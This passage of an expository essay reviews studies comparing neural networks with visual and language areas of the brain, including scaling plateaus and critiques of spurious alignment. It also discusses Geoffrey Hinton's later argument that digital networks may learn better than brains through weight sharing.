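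They compared these recordings with thousands of convolutional networks and found that the better a network sorted objects into categories, the better it tended to predict IT. The correlation was 0.55 among about 2,000 networks picked at random, and 0.78 among a similar number tuned for categorisation by a search. The top layer of their best network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, almost twice as much as any earlier model, and the layer below it explained 51.7% in V4. They used neural data only to fit the linear map. A hypothetical observer who knew every object's category predicted IT less well than the network did, so the network had captured more than the categories.

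In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues applied the method to 43 language models. They used three sets of recordings: functional MRI scans of people reading short passages, recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface while people read sentences, and functional MRI scans of people listening to stories. Functional MRI tracks neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. The best model, GPT2-XL, scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling for passages and sentences, and 32% for stories.

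The ceilings were very low, with correlations of 0.32 for passages, 0.17 for sentences and 0.20 for stories. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in a recording, and 0.17 for about 3%. "Nearly 100%" therefore meant nearly all of the small part of the variation that was predictable. By comparison, the paper gives a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from monkey IT.

Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), but models that were better at other language tasks did not. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. GPT2-XL scored about 51% on average even before training, when its weights were random, which suggested that its architecture was somewhat brain-like.

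### Bigger networks and a plateau

Better networks no longer mean much better models of visual cortex. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks and tested them on benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public collection. The benchmarks compare networks with recordings from four areas of monkey visual cortex, and with the mistakes primates make when they recognise objects. If C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the results follow two curves:

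neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

| Operations in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

If these curves hold, networks will eventually make the same mistakes as primates on this benchmark, but their similarity to neurons will level off just below 0.48. The behavioural prediction extrapolates far beyond the data.

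*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports a plateau in all eight datasets examined, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of recording from people. Adding training images raised the scores more than adding weights did. In the 2024 study, networks trained only on scenes fell below the curve for networks trained on varied objects, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

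The training objective had surprisingly little effect on the final score. Networks that learned from unlabelled images levelled off at about the same score as networks that learned from labels. The objective does, however, affect which of a network's layers match which brain areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that V4 usually matched a later layer than V1, the first visual area of the cortex, as their order in the brain would suggest. But both areas matched the same layer in networks trained to detect edges or solve jigsaws, and in an untrained network.

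The plateau may partly reflect how little brain data there is. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the linear map on more pictures raised scores more than anything else they tried. For four of the eight datasets, their curves reach a perfect score with unlimited pictures, though that is a bold extrapolation. Training the networks directly on brain recordings helped much less. It raised one transformer's average score from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its accuracy at classifying images from 78.3% to 76.9%.

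Language models seem to stop getting better at predicting brain activity at a fairly small size. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did clearly worse. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports conflicting results on size. One group found that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but another found that larger models' advantage shrank or even reversed when they compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same dimensions. A larger model gives the linear map more inputs, which can raise the score even if the model represents language no better.

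In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues give a good reason to expect a plateau. They compared models of eight sizes, at 34 stages of training, with the human language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. The models' similarity to this network tracked their grasp of linguistic rules more closely than their reasoning or knowledge of the world. People rely on other parts of the brain for much of their reasoning, so there is no reason to expect a model to become more like the language network as it learns to reason better.

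### Whether networks converge on one representation

Some kinds of network match the visual cortex much better than others after a little training, but these differences mostly disappear after a lot of training. Gokce and colleagues suggest that large networks are converging on a common way of representing images. This resembles the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that networks trained in different ways converge because they are all modelling the same world. If that is right, brains might converge on the same representation too.

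However, equal scores are weak evidence of convergence. Suppose half of a brain area's predictable activity depends on an object's shape and half on its texture. A network that represents only shape and a network that represents only texture would both score 50%, even though they have nothing in common. *Back to the Feature* makes a similar point about language models, that a single score establishes a similarity but doesn't identify the features that produce it.

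*Only Brains Align with Brains* describes a stricter test. Each area of visual cortex resembles some of the other areas more than others, and this pattern is very similar from one person to the next. A network layer that works like area V4 should resemble each of the other areas as much as V4 does. Even top-ranked networks often failed this test, and networks with nearly equal scores for an area differed sharply. Rankings also depend on the similarity measure researchers choose. Large vision networks may be converging with one another, but they haven't converged on the organisation that human brains share.

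### Sentence length, sentence position and shuffled data

Reanalysis of the same data has seriously weakened the 2021 language results. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Brain activity drifts slowly, so recordings taken close together are similar whatever the person is reading. A model that represents neighbouring sentences as similar can therefore score higher on the test set.

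Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a model that contains no information about language. It only gives similar codes to sentences close together in the same passage and unrelated codes to sentences from different passages. With the shuffled data, it predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better. For the passages, it accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained.

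Keeping each passage entirely in one set or the other fixes this. The model without language then scores zero, as it must, and GPT2-XL scores lower than before but still clearly above zero. The advantage that Schrimpf and colleagues reported for models that read only from left to right disappears, but models that take context into account still beat models that give each word one fixed code.

The earlier analysis *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) explained why an untrained model had seemed brain-like. For the passages, sentence length and position accounted for 98% to 100% of the untrained model's score. A network with random weights can encode length because the researchers add up its activity over all the words in a sentence. That activity is positive on average, so a 12-word sentence gives roughly twice the total of a six-word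 one. Length, position and a fixed code for each word together accounted for 81% of the trained model's score in one experiment and 90% in another, leaving little for grammar or context to explain.

The best reply I have found is on *Open reviews* (2025), a page on the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase's website. The review accepts the correction but warns against applying it to the whole field, because most of the published work it checked had kept neighbouring data together. It also notes that the 2021 datasets were small and unusual. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores appeared in a study that scanned 100 people's brains, and in another whose participants each listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues also say their paper is not a blanket critique.

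Some results also count against the idea that the similarity is all an artefact. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations survive when researchers reduce the number of dimensions, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes work in which researchers used a GPT-based encoding model to choose sentences that should strongly excite or quieten the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants, which sentence length and position can't easily explain. But the responses depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, so researchers might have chosen similar sentences using a much simpler theory.

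*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports on models trained to become either less or more similar to brain recordings. The less similar models did worse on linguistic tests, although in one comparison the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the more similar models did better. This suggests that at least some of what similarity scores measure is useful for language.

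### Controlled experiments and adversarial images

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues object that networks can predict brain data well and still fail the experiments psychologists use to study how people see. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's shape and skin texture appear together, so a network that relies on texture can predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. An experiment can separate the two by filling the outline of a cat with elephant skin. People tend to call the result a cat, while standard networks trained on ImageNet have tended to call it an elephant.

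Better scores on photographs don't resolve this objection, because the new test pictures still contain both features. The rising behavioural scores are more relevant, since they compare mistakes as well as successes. But a benchmark of ordinary objects can't show which features led to a mistake unless researchers vary those features separately.

Adversarial images, like Hinton's panda that a network takes for an ostrich, expose a larger difference. An attacker can make one by calculating how the error would change with each pixel rather than with each weight, and then shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, is barely visible. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the unit's total rises by:

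150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

With random signs, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by only about 0.04. Random noise can therefore have almost no effect on a network that still fails badly when someone tailors the noise to it.

An encoding model would also fail on the panda. It predicts neurons' responses from the network's activity, so if the network represents the picture as an ostrich, the model should predict a brain response suited to an ostrich, even though the person still sees a panda. High scores on ordinary pictures therefore don't guarantee that a network and a brain rely on the same features.

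The comparison is a little unfair to networks, because attackers can calculate a network's gradient but not a person's. People might also have adversarial images that are much harder to find. But that wouldn't explain why the images that fool networks trouble people so little, a difference Hinton attributes to networks' lack of top-down reconstruction. Training networks against such images helps somewhat. When Gokce and Schrimpf did this, the networks' brain scores improved, but only along the existing curve, with no sign of a higher plateau.

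### What similar representations reveal about learning

Even a perfect brain score would be weak evidence that the brain follows a gradient. The best network in the 2014 vision study predicted IT far better than earlier models had, yet it did not learn its filters by backpropagation. Yamins and colleagues drew the filter weights at random and used a search, closer to evolution than to gradient descent, to adjust general settings such as the number of layers and the range of the random weights.

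Some similarity doesn't require learning. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks had fairly high neural scores before training. This may be because the brain and the network both apply similar local filters across the whole image. Sentence length can't explain the scores, since these are vision networks.

The objective is nearly as hard to infer as the learning rule. The neuroscientists Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argue that language models resemble brains because both contain generally useful features, whether or not the brain's objective is to predict the next word. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes this as an alternative to explaining the resemblance by a shared objective. It reports that similarity depends on a model's training data rather than on the type of language, which also suggests that much of the similarity comes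 from the material learned.

Bayes' rule illustrates how weak the evidence is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that representations as similar as today's would have a 90% chance of appearing if brains follow a gradient and a 75% chance if they don't. Someone who had given the middle version of the shared principle a 10% chance should then raise it to about 12%.

How a network's weights change during learning could be more informative than the trained network. In the two-unit chain from earlier, with weights of 0.5 and 2, the first step of backpropagation raises the first weight four times as much as the second. If the error travels back through a fixed feedback weight of 1 instead, the first weight rises only twice as much. Both networks eventually give the right answer. After training, an encoding model couldn't distinguish their hidden units, because the units differ only in scale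 and a linear map corrects for scale. The ratio between the two weights' first changes would distinguish the learning rules, and it doesn't depend on how fast either network learns.

There is already some evidence that networks with similar final scores develop differently during training. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, convolutional networks started out fairly similar to the brain, while vision transformers took much longer to become so. A transformer that learned from unlabelled images became similar in far fewer training steps than one that learned from labels. But these networks differed in architecture or objective, and they all learned by backpropagation.

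To test the learning rule, researchers would have to train networks with the same architecture, images and objective, one by backpropagation and others by rivals such as predictive coding. They could then compare the order in which features appear, and how much each layer changes, with repeated recordings from animals learning the same task. They would need to fit the linear map only once, since refitting it at every stage could hide the changes they were looking for.

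## Hinton's later view that machines learn differently and perhaps better

Two networks can develop similar representations even if they learn by different rules. Since 2023 Hinton has thought that this may be true of people and language models, and that the models may have the better rule. This was a large change of mind, because he had spent fifty years expecting machines to improve as they became more like brains.

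### How his position changed

In September 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that further progress in AI would probably require replacing backpropagation with entirely new methods. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said, according to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). He thought the future depended on some graduate student who was "deeply suspicious of everything I have said". Other scientists at the conference he was attending thought backpropagation still had a core role, and the language models that followed, which are trained with backpropagation, have proved them right.

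Hinton then became more hopeful about backpropagation as an account of the brain. In 2019 he said the brain computes a gradient, and in the 2020 review he and Lillicrap's group argued that the cortex could approximate backpropagation. In 2022 he moved away from backpropagation with his forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass.

The larger change in Hinton's view came in the spring of 2023. He described it that October on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, whose transcript was published as *CBMM10 Panel*. While thinking about how to make computing use less energy, he had an "epiphany" that digital networks might be a better form of intelligence than ours, one that could not evolve because it needs so much energy. He no longer really believed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. He also thought that new developments in AI might reveal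 little about the brain, which he called "a radically new thought for me". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on the same panel that he had realised four or five years earlier that AI systems were diverging from the brain.

Hinton made one exception, for fast weights, the temporary connection strengths he had been interested in since 1973. A graphics processor is efficient because it applies one set of weights to many examples at once, which it can't do if every example has its own fast weights. A brain doesn't have this problem because it handles one situation at a time, so Hinton expected fast weights to become useful once engineers had different hardware.

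### Mortal and digital computation

Hinton's argument starts from the separation of software and hardware in digital computers. Copying a network's weights to a second machine produces a network that behaves identically, and the knowledge survives as long as the weights are stored somewhere. In what he calls mortal computation, the knowledge works only in the device that learned it and is lost when that device is destroyed.

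Mortal computation uses much less energy than digital computation. A digital chip has to run its transistors at high power to keep each one reliably on or off, and it breaks every multiplication into many small steps. Multiplying two 16-digit binary numbers by the schoolbook method takes 16 × 16 = 256 one-digit products. In an analogue device, the input can be a voltage and the weight a conductance, which measures how easily current flows. A voltage of 0.2 across a conductance of 3 produces a current of 0.6. Currents from several connections add together where the wires meet, which gives the unit's weighted sum without any digital arithmetic. Stellar Moments' *Living with Alien Beings* (2026), a summary of the lecture Hinton gave at Queen's University in Canada in January 2026, reports his estimate that this reduces the number of operations per multiplication by a factor of about 256.

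Analogue parts, however, are never quite identical. Suppose a connection set to 1.0 acts like 1.1 on one chip and 0.9 on another. Learning on the first chip will have adjusted the other connections to suit the 1.1, so the same settings will work less well on the second. Copying between brains is even harder because they are wired differently, so a synapse in one has no exact counterpart in another.

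These quirks also make backpropagation difficult, because it needs an accurate model of what each connection does to the signal. An analogue device therefore needs a learning procedure that works without one. According to the abstract of Hinton's May 2023 lecture in Cambridge (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), backpropagation scales much better than "any procedure yet found for analog hardware". Hinton concluded that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

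That comparison covers only procedures that people have found. Evolution has had much longer, and in his 2014 slides Hinton asked whether anyone really believed it could not find an efficient method. If he was right to doubt this, engineers' failure to train analogue chips well is weak evidence that brains learn badly.

### What copies gain by sharing weights

The advantage Hinton emphasises most is that identical copies of a network can pool what they learn. For example, a connection might have a weight of 2.4 in two copies that read different text. Training on its own text would raise the weight by 0.2 in one copy and leave it unchanged in the other. Both copies adopt the average change, 0.1, and move to 2.5. As long as the copies start each round with the same weights, the average of their gradients is the gradient for all the text they read between them, so each copy changes as if it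 had read all of it.

People have to teach each other with words. In The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a transcript of a podcast interview, Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people transfer about 10 bits a second. He reasons that listeners learn from surprise. Someone who hears "fish and" expects "chips", so they would learn less from that word than from "cucumber". If the listener gave "chips" a probability of 90%, the word carries log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. If they gave "cucumber" a probability of 1 in 10,000, it carries about 13 bits.

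An independent estimate is fairly close to Hinton's. In an Oxford lecture in May 2023, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence said that a person speaking at a good rate conveys about 2,000 bits a minute (University of Oxford, 2023). That is about 33 bits a second, or about three times Hinton's rate. The difference is small compared with the figures for machines, which vary much more from one talk to another.

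| Occasion | Bits exchanged by copies | Bits exchanged by people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast, June 2025 | Trillions a second | 10 a second | Over 100 billion |
| Lecture in Hobart, January 2026 | 1 billion | 100 in a sentence | 10 million |
| Podcast, June 2026 | About 1 trillion per exchange | 100 in a sentence | 10 billion |

The Hobart figures come from Stellar Moments' *AI and Our Future* (2026), and the June 2026 figures come from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. The sentence length comes from Hinton's other talks. Saying a trillion bits aloud would take about 3,200 years at 10 bits a second, or about 950 years at Lawrence's rate.

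These ratios measure the size of the message, which can be far larger than the amount of new information in it. Each copy computes its weight changes from the text it has just read and the weights that all the copies already have, so the changes can't contain more new information than the text. At the six bits per word that Hinton used at Queen's, a copy that reads 1,000 words and then sends out a trillion numbers passes on at most 6,000 bits of new information. It could send the text instead, using a tiny fraction of the data.

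Sharing weights saves the work of learning from the text. Hinton's example at Queen's was a thousand students who each take one course and end up knowing the material from all thousand. With 10,000 copies, each benefits from 10,000 times as much reading as it did itself. That factor is a better measure of the advantage than a ratio of ten billion, but it still overstates it, because averaging 10,000 suggested weight changes produces one well-informed step rather than 10,000 steps. The advantage is still enormous, and no group of people can do the same.

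Networks that aren't identical can learn from each other by distillation, in which one network imitates another's outputs. The teacher network supplies a probability for each of perhaps 32,000 possible next pieces of text, instead of only the right answer. Even the small probabilities help the student network learn which things are similar. For example, a network that misidentifies a BMW is much more likely to choose a garbage truck than a carrot. Distillation is the closest machine equivalent of human teaching, but it conveys more information, because a human teacher can't give a student 32,000 probabilities with every word.

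Neither kind of sharing depends on backpropagation. Digital networks could average their weights even if they learned by predictive coding, while two brains couldn't average their synapses even if both used backpropagation exactly. Hinton's point about copies is therefore compatible with every version of the shared principle, including the strong one.

### More facts in fewer connections

Hinton's case that the learning rule itself is better relies on a different comparison. In October 2023 he told Scott Pelley on the television programme *60 Minutes* that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". He took this to suggest that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections", as quoted by Digital Scholarship. In Hobart he said that GPT-5 had about 1% as many connections as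 a brain and knew thousands of times more than a person. Even if "thousands" means only one thousand, those figures would give the model 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

But a brain can't store facts it has never encountered. We can use Hinton's round numbers to estimate how much language each kind of network can learn from. The person in the table below listens nonstop for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The model has a trillion weights and learns from about 27 trillion words, as much text as Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned from.

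| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² |
| Language received | 10⁹ seconds × 10 bits = 10¹⁰ bits | 2.7 × 10¹³ words × 6 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Language per connection | 0.0001 bits | 160 bits |

Per connection, the model receives about 1.6 million times as much language as a person, which is more than enough to explain why it holds 100,000 times as much knowledge. The estimate is rough, since people also learn facts by looking and much of the model's text is repetitive. But even a perfect learning rule could not have filled a person's synapses with facts from conversation, so we can't conclude from these counts that the brain's rule is worse.

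Hassabis similarly compared the internet, on the MIT panel, to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, a resource that already existed when engineers needed it. By 2026 Hinton's own explanation had moved in this direction. According to the Hobart summary, he attributes GPT-5's knowledge to copies that read different parts of the internet and share their weights. If sharing explains why the model knows so much, that knowledge is no longer good evidence for a better learning rule.

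Factual recall is also a narrow measure of what a network knows. Much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and remembering personal experiences. Hinton said in the 2025 podcast that machines would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, and he recommended plumbing as a career. A plumber's physical skill must also take up synapses, but a count of facts doesn't include it.

It is also unclear whether one synapse should count as one weight. A synapse may be much noisier than a stored number. If the brain averages 100 independent noisy synapses to get one reliable connection, the noise falls by a factor of ten, but the brain's hundredfold advantage in connections disappears. However, a synapse that changes on several time scales could store more information than a weight does. The total number of connections is also uncertain. The earlier estimate of 600 trillion to a quadrillion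 would make the brain look even less efficient than Hinton claims.

Hinton also thinks small networks pack knowledge well because a network with too few connections to store every fact separately has to find what the facts have in common. Before GPT-4 could search the web, he asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, since a heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter and a bomb produces neutrons faster as its neutrons multiply, though on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton thinks GPT-4 learned the analogy in training because it saved space. One good answer can't establish when the model learned it, but the compression argument is plausible. It also implies that a brain, with 100,000 synapses for every second of life, has much less need to compress. Backpropagation may be better at fitting a lot of experience into few connections,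 while the brain's rule may be better at learning a lot from little experience.

### The case for the brain's rule

Hinton does not accept that brains are much better at learning from little experience. On the MIT panel he said that researchers used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that started from nothing. He argued that an undergraduate and a large language model differ much less in how many examples they need to learn a new task, because both have already learned a great deal and can use it to form expectations.

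This correction is fair, but it concerns a different kind of learning. A language model usually learns a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing any weights. The comparison shows that training produced a good learner, but not how efficient the training was.

Song, Bogacz and colleagues think the brain's rule is the better one for the conditions animals face, such as learning from one experience at a time without damaging what they already know. Their theory of prospective configuration, in which activity settles before connections change, has worked in simulations, but on tasks far smaller than those that changed Hinton's mind. Hassabis is closer to Hinton about engineering, but he said in 2023 that the way AI systems are trained could leave large holes in their knowledge that people can't have because of the way they learn. He thought dealing with this might take new theories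 of learning.

A fair test of whether backpropagation learns better than the brain's rule would use each to train networks of the same size on the same data. Nobody can run this test because the brain's rule is unknown. Backpropagation has outperformed the proposed substitutes on the hardest tasks, which is good evidence that it is better than those substitutes, but the brain could be using a better rule than any of them.

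### How much of the 2019 argument survives

Hinton still holds the weak version of the shared principle. On the MIT panel he credited neuroscience with the idea that big networks can do complicated things by changing their connection strengths, and at Queen's he described human memory as connection strengths that generate a plausible reconstruction of an event. In Hobart he said that language models understand what they say "pretty much the same way we do". The abstract of his May 2026 lecture at MIT (MIT IMES, *Judith Richter Lecture*) compares understanding a sentence to folding a protein. Each word's meaning shifts until all the meanings fit together, much as a chain of amino acids folds until compatible parts are next to each other. He means this to describe both people and machines, and it could be true even if they learn by different rules.

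He hasn't given up the middle version either. In the 2025 podcast he said that nobody knows how the brain gets the information about whether to strengthen or weaken a connection, which he called "the crucial thing", but he takes it for granted that the brain does get it. In *Two Paths to Intelligence* (July 2023), he was still speculating about how a brain could implement something like a transformer.

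Hinton's later view most weakens the strong version of the claim that brains and artificial networks share a computational principle. He did not commit to that version in 2019, but the 2020 review made a hopeful case for something close to it. If backpropagation is a better algorithm than the brain's, the brain must be using something else, or at best a poor approximation. Hinton has presented this as probable, not as a finding, and in June 2026 he attributed the advantage to something other than the algorithm. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him as saying that digital AIs have "this thing that's much better than our brains", and he goes on to describe copies that share their weights.

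His new view therefore doesn't contradict his claim that the brain learns by changing connection strengths, but it weakens one of his reasons for thinking the brain follows a gradient. In 2019 he treated the success of gradient descent in large networks as evidence about the brain. If those networks succeed because they can be copied exactly, train on enormous amounts of text and use more energy than any animal could, they might have succeeded just as well even if brains learned in an entirely different way.
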